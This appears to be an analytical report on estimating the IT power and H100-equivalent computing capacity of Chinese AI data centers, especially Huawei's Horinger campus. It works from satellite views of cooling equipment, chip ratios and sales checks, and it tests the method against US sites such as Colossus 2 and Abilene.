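The range is wider when other chips are included. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site has only 32,000 H100e on 169 MW, because it assumes the buildings contain Nvidia's H20, a lower-performance chip made for the Chinese market. The last column of the table applies each ratio to 170 MW, Epoch AI's estimate of the IT power now in use at Horinger.

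| Chip | Basis for the ratio | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e on 170 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 189 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Horinger, planned Building 6 | 274 | 47,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Horinger, Buildings 2, 4 and 5 | 489 | 83,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 chips on 148 MW | 675 | 115,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Colossus 2 | 1,175 | 200,000 |

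The Ascend 950DT is newer than the 910C but slower at eight-bit arithmetic, where it is about half as fast as an H100. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the two processor dies in each chip smaller, about 400 square millimetres instead of 665, so that fewer would have manufacturing defects. An analyst who assumed that newer chips always provide more computing per megawatt would badly overestimate the computing capacity of Horinger's next building.

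H100e measures only peak arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that operations per second don't fully capture a chip's performance. The H20, for example, has fast memory, which makes it more useful for answering users' requests than its H100e figure suggests. The 910C probably performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's.

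The paper figure looks sound. Gizmochina (2025) reports Huawei's claim that a CloudMatrix 384 reaches 300 petaflops, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ for each of its 384 chips. Huawei's figure is for 16-bit precision, at which an H100 reaches about 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so the ratio of Huawei's chip to an H100 is 0.79.

### Three zones with nearly identical buildings

Huawei's campus occupies three separate zones, called West, South and North, in the Horinger New Area. Satellite images show the demolition of the villages that stood there before. All three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, so an estimate based on floor area would have treated them alike.

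In an image from 18 August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the building next to it has no rooftop cooling equipment that Cottier and Bye could make out. The buildings in the South zone have many more towers and chillers. Because racks of AI servers need a lot of cooling, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out.

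Sparse cooling could also mean that workers hadn't finished installing it, but this is less likely because the equipment in the North and South zones hadn't changed for at least six months. Leaving out the North zone is reasonable, although Huawei could still add cooling there later.

That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. Dense cooling doesn't prove that a building holds AI chips, so Cottier and Bye also rely on Huawei documents that describe the campus as using "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large models. They think the campus probably has a variety of customers and uses, so some of the power may go to ordinary cloud computing.

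### From 286 MW to 81,000 H100-equivalents

The cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings. Epoch AI then makes two reductions that are easy to miss in the headline figures:

1. It multiplies the capacity by the rack occupancy rate reported for the Horinger New Area, about 76%. This leaves 216 MW.
2. It subtracts 46 MW for Building 2, which had shown no sign of operation. This leaves 170 MW in the three buildings it judges to be running.

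To estimate which chips each building holds, Cottier and Bye assume four months between sale and installation, slightly longer than the quarter Epoch AI usually assumes. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so its chips would have been sold by about February, when Huawei was selling both the 910C and the older 910B. They therefore assume that Building 1 holds a mix of the two, mostly 910Cs, and that the later buildings hold only 910Cs.

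The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide nearly all of the estimated 81,000 H100e. The 0.76 is unrelated to the 76% occupancy rate. Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the total.

The total depends heavily on Building 5, which accounts for about half of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's timeline adds 83 MW when it starts running, compared with 42 to 46 MW for each of the other three buildings, although all four look much the same apart from their roofs. If Huawei gave Building 5 extra cooling as a reserve or for future chips, and it contains no more chips than Building 4, the total falls to about 63,000 H100e.

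### What makes the interval so wide

The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, and the cooling model is probably the largest reason. Its errors are within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling count as equal errors, they would be within a factor of about 1.54 in 90% of cases.

The table changes one input at a time. The range for cooling comes from that error rate, while the other alternatives are illustrative.

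| Input | Assumption behind the 81,000 | Alternative | Resulting H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling | Central estimate | 1.54 times lower or higher | 53,000–125,000 |
| Fill rate | 76% | 50% or 100% | 53,000–107,000 |
| Combined overhead per chip | About 1.74 | 2.0 | 70,000 |
| Delay longer than four months | Building 1 has mostly 910Cs | Older chips halve its capacity | 72,000 |
| Delay shorter than four months | Building 5 has only 910Cs | It has Ascend 950s instead | 64,000 |

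If the errors are independent, cooling accounts for about 40% of the interval's width, measured as variance on the logarithmic scale. The fill rate is the second-largest contributor. It has as large an effect as cooling on the low side but a smaller one on the high side, because the fill rate can't exceed 100%.

Even this could understate the cooling error, because Epoch AI had reference values for only a few sites when it tuned the model. The dense buildings at Horinger have cooling towers, and at Google's Omaha site, using the towers' nominal rating would probably have caused a twofold overestimate. An error of that size at Horinger would put the true figure near 40,000 H100e, close to the bottom of the interval.

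The delay matters only if Huawei was changing chip models at the time, because it could then affect which type a building contains. Huawei sold 910Cs throughout 2025, so a few more months would make no difference for Building 4, which was running by May 2026. Building 5 is less certain because it was running by August 2026, and Huawei had begun mass-producing the 950PR, another version of the Ascend 950, in the first quarter. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of these in 2026 but only 430,000 910Cs.

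There is still a good argument for 910Cs. Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, the first stage of answering a user's request. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's, which makes it a less obvious choice for a campus with servers also meant for training.

### Checking the estimate against Huawei's sales

Cottier and Bye checked whether Huawei had sold enough chips to fill the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. With the four-month delay, Horinger would have used 11% of the 910Cs available to install by August. That is a plausible share for a flagship campus of the company that designs the chips.

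SemiAnalysis separately counted 653,000 910Cs for 2025. Horinger's 105,000 would be 16% of that total, even before adding the chips from early 2026, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Epoch AI's sales figures.

But the check isn't very demanding, because even the top of the interval, 141,000 H100e, corresponds to about 185,000 910Cs, or 20% of Epoch AI's total, which is possible. The sales figures therefore rule out a gross error but don't narrow the interval. They would be more useful if analysts had estimates for every large Huawei site, because the sites together couldn't contain more chips than Huawei had sold.

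### If the halls hold Nvidia chips, or stand partly empty

The interval depends on the assumption that the chips are Ascends. If the same 170 MW supplied smuggled B200s or B300s, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the interval. With H100s, it would have 115,000, which is within the interval. With H20s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for part of this period, it would have 32,000, just below the bottom. The rooftop cooling equipment could be the same in all of these cases.

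Huawei has little reason to fill its own showcase with a competitor's chips, so this risk is small at Horinger, but it is much larger elsewhere in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reported plans for 39 Chinese data centers with about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, including about 80,500 at one site. Applying the 910C ratio to a site like that would give too low a figure even if the power estimate were exact.

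Empty racks cause the opposite error. Epoch AI's 76% figure covers the whole Horinger New Area, not just Huawei's racks. Huawei may fill its buildings faster than the average operator there, or it may leave racks empty because it can sell the chips to someone else.

Outsiders disagree about how common empty data halls are in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, call it "lazy" to assume that the country's data centers are empty, although reports of high vacancy rates persist. The shortage of Chinese chips is a more specific reason to expect unfilled space at the largest new AI sites. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report, from one unnamed source, that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only domestic chips and has switched on part of it. If the gigawatt covers the whole facility and the peak PUE is 1.4, filling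 it would take about 460,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly a third of the 1.5 million chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An analyst who assumed that such a site opened with full racks would probably overestimate its computing capacity by a wide margin.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Colossus 2 has an estimated 1,112,000 H100e, about 14 times as much as Horinger, which puts the Huawei campus at 7%. Cottier and Bye rank Colossus 2 first in the world by computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power. The gap has two parts:

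- Power: 946 MW ÷ 170 MW ≈ 5.6
- Computing per megawatt: 1,175 ÷ 476 ≈ 2.5

Multiplied together, they give about 14. The site's average of 476 H100e per megawatt is a little below the 910C's ratio because Building 1 has older chips. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gap comes from the amount of power and the rest from the chips. China's abundant electricity could help Huawei close the part due to power, but Huawei would still need chips for each additional megawatt.

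The estimate for Colossus 2 is more reliable than the one for Horinger. SpaceX's filing gives chip numbers for all three phases of Colossus 2, at least 440,000 in total, and Epoch AI found that the site's cooling and gas turbines supported similar amounts of power. Horinger has no published chip count. If the Colossus 2 figure is right, the estimate for Horinger is between 3% and 13% of it.

An analyst can be quite confident that Horinger is several times smaller than Colossus 2, because this holds under every error considered here. If Huawei filled all 286 MW with 910Cs and ran all four buildings, Horinger would have about 140,000 H100e, or 13% of Colossus 2. Even 170 MW of smuggled B200s would bring it only to 18%. The analyst can't be as confident that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power rather than 4% or 12%.

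The gap seems unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Building 6 opens. Colossus 2 should have 1,824,000 H100e a year earlier. Huawei reportedly designed Building 6 for 100,000 chips. At 76% occupancy it would hold 76,000, which would add only about 38,000 H100e if they are Ascend 950DTs. Horinger's power would double from today's level, while its computing capacity would rise by about three-quarters. One unconfirmed report mentions a second phase that could bring the site to as many as 50 buildings.

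### The other leading Chinese sites

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center hubs and examined several of the largest candidates closely. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, in eastern China.

Epoch AI puts the Ulanqab campus at 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, and projects 388,000 on 700 MW for the third quarter of 2027. VNET says the campus is designed for large language models and handles training. The chips are much less certain than at Horinger, because VNET rents out space and Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a speculative owner and user. Epoch AI assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs. With H20s, the same 221 MW would provide about 42,000 H100e, and with B200s or B300s, about 260,000.

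Epoch AI also seems to have used a different conversion for Ulanqab. Its figures there work out at 557 H100e per megawatt, compared with 489 for the same chip at Horinger. The ratio is 1.14, which matches the usual allowance for equipment outside the servers, so the Ulanqab calculation may have left that allowance out. With the Horinger conversion, Ulanqab would have about 108,000 H100e, which fits better with Cottier and Bye's description of it as only slightly larger.

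Ulanqab also does worse on the sales check. By Epoch AI's figure, the campus would have contained about 162,000 910Cs by December 2025. If Huawei produced SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 at an even pace through the year, it had made about 435,000 by the end of August, three months before the chips had to be running. More than a third of those would have had to go to this one campus. ByteDance is a big enough buyer to make that possible, but such a large share is a good reason to suspect that some of the halls contain other chips or aren't full.

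At Wuhu, by contrast, there is direct reporting on the chips. Li reports in *Huawei debuts 'nuclear-grade' AI supernode, but power-hungry design puts cooling to test* that Huawei was deploying the CloudMatrix 384 there at large scale, and Gizmochina dates the start of that service to April 2025. An analyst can therefore use the 910C ratio for Wuhu's early buildings with more confidence than at Ulanqab. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about power and how many racks Huawei has filled.

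## Testing the estimates on American sites of known size

Nobody outside Huawei can check the Horinger estimate against a meter or a chip count. In the United States, utilities, permits and company filings sometimes give a data center's actual or approximate power. Analysts can estimate the power of such a site from the outside and compare the result with the published figure. They then have to judge whether their estimates would be as accurate at a site whose owner publishes nothing.

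### Six estimates for one building at Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene has eight buildings. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

In September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight Abilene buildings, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) notes that this matches the IT power that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. A total of 147 MW per building therefore implies a peak PUE of about 1.43.

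Two rough calculations give similar answers:

- Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At the Colossus 2 ratio of about 2,180 W per chip, they need 109 MW of IT power, 6% more than the reported figure.
- The campus has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW one. Shared among eight buildings, that is 150 MW each.

The agreement is good, but much of it depends on company disclosures. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity and the number of chips, so an exaggeration by Crusoe could have skewed two of the methods. An analyst who had only one of the six estimates could have been from 5% too low to 29% too high, with no way of telling which.

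### How accurate is the cooling model?

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates for them were almost exactly right. One of the two seems to be Google's Omaha site, where the cooling towers' rated capacity is probably about twice the IT power. At other sites, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

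This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning. The range also assumes that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly, so it excludes the original mistake at Fairwater, where misidentifying the cooling type inflated the estimate about fourfold.

The reference values can be wrong too. Epoch AI uses the same factor of 1.14 for every type of chip, so IT power calculated from a chip count is itself an estimate. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a stock-market filing, provides some outside support for the server power figures. It gives about 130 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, the same as Scher and Thiergart's estimate two years earlier. But SpaceX may have calculated its figure from the same manufacturer's ratings instead of measuring the power.

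Epoch AI is more cautious in expecting 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would then be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fewer than 60% of new estimates would be between 77% and 118% of the true value. Epoch AI evidently, and sensibly, expects to do worse on new sites than on its reference sites. If it had estimated all 96 data centers in its database from cooling alone, about 19 of the estimates would be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

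### A wide range at Colossus 1

Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers this consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would also have been consistent with 220 or 480 MW. The Federation's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so this judgement isn't fully independent.

The 300 MW figure may not be right either. It is the grid power that xAI requested from the utility. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts the IT power alone at 340 MW, or 476 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. Gas turbines could supply the difference. If 476 MW is correct, the best estimates were those near the top of the range, and an analyst who chose 200 MW would have missed more than half of the site's power.

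### The dispute over Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Epoch AI replied two days later in a post that 3DTested reproduces. Epoch AI agreed that the data center was running but said it "likely won't reach 1 GW of power until May". It wrote that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

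A satellite image of the site showed about 350 MW of cooling. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, that would support 318 MW of IT power, enough for about 146,000 of the site's chips. Running 550,000 would take roughly 1,200 MW. Musk might have meant the power of the whole facility, but at a peak PUE of 1.4 that would be only about 445 MW.

Later images showed the missing equipment arriving. The table gives Epoch AI's current reconstruction.

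| Image | What it showed | IT power in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers; turbines not fully connected | None yet |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of dry coolers almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

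At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility's total power capacity rose from 686 MW in early April to 1,324 MW in mid-June. It therefore passed a gigawatt at about the time Epoch AI had predicted, and around four months after Musk said it had.

The company's own figures also contradict Musk. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, listed two clusters already running at Colossus 2 in its June filing, one with 210 MW of "compute power" and one with 220 MW. A further phase of more than 400 MW is still to come. SpaceX gives about 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. It nevertheless credits xAI with the first "gigawatt-scale" training cluster, so Musk may have been counting both sites or equipment that wasn't running yet. The filing's figures deserve more trust than a social media post because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

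Satellite imagery succeeded here, but the case was easy. The analysts only had to tell about 445 MW from 1,000 MW, so they could have been wrong by a factor of two and still reached the right conclusion. If Musk had claimed 550 MW, they couldn't have refuted him from the image.

The megawatts in the table are also weaker evidence for the cooling model than they look, because Epoch AI gets them by multiplying the filing's figures by 1.14 and uses the images mainly to decide when each phase started. The June image is the most useful test, since the estimate from cooling was about 90% of the final figure. But the final figure assumes that SpaceX finished the next phase at its announced size.

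The turbines provide another check. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, estimated that 59 were visible in satellite images by mid-May, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. That is close to the 1,324 MW the facility would need at its peak, which suggests that the power supply was big enough, although a site rarely uses the full capacity of its turbines.

### Five forecasts that were all too early

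Forecasts are a fairer test in one respect, because nobody can tune a model to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five American sites would pass a gigawatt of total facility power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) gives a later date for the New Carlisle campus, based on satellite analysis. The other outcomes come from Epoch AI's own later estimates.

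| Site | Predicted date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 |
| Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Still below 1 GW in late 2026, with 636 MW of IT power |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Still below 1 GW in late 2026, with less than 473 MW of IT power |
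| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

All five dates were too early. Three sites were two to four months late, which isn't bad for projects of this size. The Microsoft and Meta sites missed their dates by more, but some of the difference could come from revised estimates of their size or from where Epoch AI draws their boundaries.

Some of the later dates are uncertain too. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that they were running by 23 May. In June, Cleanview cited a press release from Crusoe as evidence that they still weren't online. In the United States, a press release or an earnings call usually lets analysts correct their dates within a few months, but they may never get that information for a Chinese site.

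### Would the errors be larger in China?

Some of the method should work as well in China as in Texas. Commercial satellites photograph both places at the same resolution, so an analyst can count cooling units and measure their fans about equally well, and can use free images to date construction in both. The physics of cooling is also the same, apart from differences in local conditions that an analyst can look up. Horinger, for example, is about 1,000 metres above sea level, where the air is about a tenth thinner, so a fan that moves the same volume of air carries away about a tenth less heat.

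The errors are more likely to grow where American analysts have been relying on documents.

| What the analyst needs to know | Help available at American sites | What is usually left in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of cooling | Permits, company descriptions, drone flights | Shape of the units, vapour in winter |
| Size of the power supply | Open substations, utility statements, turbine permits | Power lines, dedicated power plants |
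| Spare cooling and empty racks | Generator permits, announced chip numbers | Occupancy rates for a whole district |
| Type and number of chips | Company filings and announcements | Sales estimates and the owner's identity |

Building design could matter as much as the missing documents. The roofs at Horinger carry both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to decide whether both cool the AI servers or whether one is for backup or other rooms. Colossus 1 is probably the closest American comparison because it also uses both, and the estimates there varied widely. Abilene uses only air-cooled chillers, so the close agreement there is a poor guide to how accurate the model is at Horinger.

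Covered substations remove one of the few ways to notice that a cooling estimate is wrong, though they don't make the estimate itself any worse. At Abilene, an analyst who had estimated 300 MW per building would have seen that the substations could supply only half of that. At a Chinese site with its transformers indoors, an analyst could miss the same mistake unless overhead power lines revealed it.

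An analyst could still catch the worst errors, such as the one at Fairwater, by comparing the estimate with the size of the building. An error of a factor of two is much more likely to go unnoticed.

Spare capacity has a similar effect. For Horinger, Epoch AI had to use an occupancy rate for the whole district, whereas Oracle announced how much capacity it had delivered at Abilene. Chinese authorities publish some documents, but the completion notice for Horinger's second building only helps to date the building.

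Suppose these problems at Chinese sites add a second error that is independent of the first and just as large. Estimates would then be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value in 80% of cases, instead of 1.4. At that level of error, a site estimated at 170 MW could have from 106 to 274 MW of IT power. Nobody has measured the second error, but even if it were this large, the method could still distinguish a 170 MW site from a gigawatt one.

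Converting power into computing capacity adds much more uncertainty than estimating the power does, because the chip type alone can change the result about sixfold. The American sites provide very little test of that step, because analysts knew from public statements that Abilene and Colossus 2 used Nvidia's Blackwell chips and didn't have to infer the type from the owner and the date.

Adding up many Chinese sites wouldn't necessarily reduce the error. If Chinese operators generally install more spare cooling than American ones, the model would overestimate nearly all of their sites, and the national total would be too high by the same proportion.

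### What a fair blind test would look like

In a blind test, analysts would commit to their estimates before seeing the answers. The organisers would need a list of data centers whose peak demand was on record but not public, and would choose sites from it at random. Using only sites that their owners publicise would over-represent large, new campuses with obvious cooling. A realistic sample would also include ordinary cloud data centers, half-empty buildings and Amazon's buildings without visible fans.

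The analysts would get satellite images and whatever else they would normally have for a Chinese site, but no permits or utility statements. They couldn't adjust the model during the test. For each site, they would name the type of cooling and give a range that they were 80% sure contained the true IT power. Hiding the name and location would help, though an experienced analyst would recognise Colossus 2 from its roof.

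The sample would have to be fairly large. If 8 of 10 true values fell inside the estimated ranges, the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate would be 44 to 97%. With 40 of 50, it would be 66 to 90%.

Data for testing the estimates may soon be easier to get. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents. Researchers would need access to the answers for individual facilities. Peak demand would make a much better test than annual consumption, which wouldn't be enough on its own. A data center that used 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year averaged 100 MW, but since average use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, its capacity could be anywhere from 125 to 167 MW.

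Even perfect results on American sites would not show how well the method works on Chinese designs. It could also be tested on buildings by Chinese companies in countries where the operator or utility is willing to share data. The DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia is a promising candidate. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data-center company, and Epoch AI estimates the campus's IT power at 473 MW.

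Epoch AI's account of its methodology describes comparisons with known sites but no blind test. The closest published example of one may be from August 2025, when SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at the site and estimated that they could cool about 200 MW, enough for 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nine months later, SpaceX disclosed that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of compute power.

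The match is impressive, but SemiAnalysis didn't rely on images alone. The same article reports that xAI had secured its allocation of chips from Nvidia, so SemiAnalysis may have known roughly how many were coming before it counted the chillers. The power figures also match less closely than they appear to. The cluster needs about 239 MW with networking included, so 200 MW of cooling would have been too little. xAI may have added chillers before the cluster started running in October.

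## China's ordinary data-center construction as the background

Companies in China are building data centers of hundreds of megawatts in several provinces at once, and national policy encourages them to. Many of these sites serve ordinary cloud customers or run chatbots. Even a perfect measurement of a site's power therefore wouldn't show that the site was unusual. To pick out a frontier training cluster, an analyst has to know what normal construction looks like in China.

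### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's internet users and companies are in the east, while much of the spare land, wind and sunshine is in the west and north. Government agencies drew up a plan in 2021 to move part of the country's computing inland, and launched it in February 2022 as Eastern Data, Western Computing. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by an intelligence company and an American policy group, lists the plan's eight hubs:

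- "Eastern" hubs, close to demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing
- "Western" hubs, close to clean power: Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia

Within the hubs, the agencies marked out ten clusters for most of the construction. The Horinger cluster, for example, covers data-center parks in Hohhot and Ulanqab.

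The original plan divided work by urgency, with western hubs handling jobs that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis. They would also host most of the largest data centers. A 2023 document encouraged companies to send AI training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) west as well, and called for the hubs to hold 60% of all new computing capacity. Strider and SCSP take the document's demand for "rigid implementation" as a sign that builders hadn't fully followed the earlier plan.

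The agencies' approvals for the hubs also required a PUE of at most 1.25 in the eastern clusters and 1.2 in the western ones, with at least 65% of the racks in use. A 2024 national action plan lowered the limit to 1.2 for projects in every hub. It also set a target of more than 80% renewable electricity for new data centers there, which Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* describes as a requirement.

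These rules reward nearby wind farms and efficient cooling, so ordinary and exceptional sites look alike. Huanqiu's *中国大唐建设内蒙古自治区的首个国资央企“零碳”数据中心* describes a fairly ordinary project in Ulanqab, where the state power company Datang planned 6,400 racks with a PUE below 1.2 and entirely renewable electricity.

The programme became more ambitious in 2026. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), a decision in April made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. The government added three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply. It also promised "hyperscale" AI clusters in its annual work report, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). A very large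 AI site in Inner Mongolia is therefore to be expected under the plan.

### What normal building looks like

Some of the largest projects come from companies with no background in AI. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports that Jinko Power, a solar-farm developer, announced plans in April for a one-gigawatt computing center in Zhongwei. Its shares rose about 40% that week. The $3.6 billion budget is far too small to fill a gigawatt with AI chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of VNET's Ulanqab campus at $8.4 billion for 221 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Jinko's budget probably covers little more than the buildings and power equipment, so someone else would have to supply the chips.

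Other hubs also have large projects. Gansu's government has pledged to speed up the cluster at Qingyang (Hu and Ma, 2026, *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*). In Wuhu, Huawei and three state telecommunications carriers are to share a "data island" on former farmland, intended to speed up inference for nearby cities, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. In Guizhou, Huawei Cloud's environmental filing covers a high-voltage substation for one phase of one data center (*贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表*, 2025). Inner Mongolia has about a seventh of China's AI computing, according to China Daily.

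| Hub and cluster | Example | Scale | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner Mongolia (Horinger) | All sites in Hohhot and Ulanqab | 291,000 petaflops in May 2026 | China Daily |
| Gansu (Qingyang) | All sites in the cluster | Over 150,000 petaflops expected in 2026 | Hu and Ma |
| Ningxia (Zhongwei) | Jinko Power's planned center | 1 GW of IT power | Yicai |
| Guizhou (Gui'an) | Huawei Cloud, one phase | Its own 220 kV substation | Huawei Cloud |
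| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (Zhangjiakou) | Alibaba's Zhangbei site | 169 MW of IT power | Epoch AI |
| Yangtze River Delta (Wuhu) | Huawei and three carriers | Reported cost of $37 billion | Tom's Hardware |

Chinese sources usually give a cluster's size in petaflops, which an analyst can't compare with megawatts without knowing the chips.

### Why estimates of the total differ fifteenfold

Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 GW of data-center capacity in China, across more than 1,000 facilities. About 20 GW more has a construction schedule, and developers have announced another 30 GW or so. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 GW by the end of 2026. Published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The researchers attribute this partly to missing documents, since the biggest tenant, ByteDance, is private, several large landlords have never listed their shares,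 and most of the sources are in Chinese.

Definitions could account for most of a gap that size:

- Counting everything with a schedule or an announcement gives about 74 GW instead of 24, a factor of 3.1.
- Total facility power is 1.4 times IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.
- China's industry ministry counts "standard racks" of 2.5 kW each. It reported 8.1 million at the end of 2023, or about 20 GW. An analyst who took these for physical racks drawing 8 kW would get 65 GW, a factor of 3.2.

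Together, these three choices change the result by a factor of almost 14. No single estimate necessarily reflects all three, but two estimates that count different things can easily differ by several gigawatts even if neither misses a building. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 30 GW is comparatively close to SemiAnalysis's count.

Xinhua gives an official total of 2,185 EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations a second) of AI computing in China for June 2026. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) gives a National Data Administration figure that is about 12% higher. Neither figure comes with the precision of the arithmetic, which matters because an H100 does about thirty times as many 8-bit operations a second as ordinary 32-bit ones. The target for 2025 was 105 EFLOPS of AI computing, but Xinhua's growth rate implies that China had about 790 by June 2025. A change of precision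 could explain part of the difference.

If the 2,185 EFLOPS are 16-bit operations, they equal the computing power of about 2.2 million H100s. That much computing would need 3.3 GW of IT power at the H100's ratio of computing to power, 4.5 GW at the Ascend 910C's and 11.7 GW at the H20's. AI would then use between a seventh and half of China's 24 GW of data-center capacity. This rough calculation suggests that at least half of that capacity is used for something other than AI.

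### Empty halls during a shortage

Reports of high data-center vacancy in China and of a shortage of AI capacity can both be true, because the empty space is often unsuitable for AI. Everlyn and colleagues explain that China's industry grew by serving retail customers, who rent a few racks at a time. The state carriers dominated that market and still own a third of national capacity.

Suppose an older hall has 2,500 racks of 4 kW each, or 10 MW, and half of them are empty. Official statistics would record 50% vacancy, but an AI developer couldn't use the space, since one modern AI rack needs more than 100 kW and liquid cooling. The 5 MW of free capacity would also be far too small. BTW Media reports that the average AI order in China now exceeds 50 MW, on contracts of 8 to 15 years. Ten such halls in different cities would have 50 MW free in total, but training one large model across them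 would be difficult.

The government's 2024 action plan called for an average of at least 60% of racks to be in use nationwide by the end of 2025, which suggests that vacancy was widespread. But at Ulanqab, Alibaba Cloud's demand rose so fast in late 2023 that its facilities ran out of capacity, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

New AI halls can also stand empty because they lack chips. Tan and colleagues nevertheless use SemiAnalysis's building-by-building data to reject the claim that Inner Mongolia's halls are largely empty. SemiAnalysis sells that data, so outsiders can't check it without paying. It is safest for analysts not to apply a national vacancy rate to a particular building, because a retail hall from 2016 and a campus that a landlord built to order for one internet company will probably have very different rates.

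### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, about 350 km from Beijing, had attracted 84 data-center projects with a planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) by the end of 2025, Caixin Global reports. Electricity there costs only 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and the average temperature is 4.3 °C. Alibaba, Huawei and Apple have computing facilities there.

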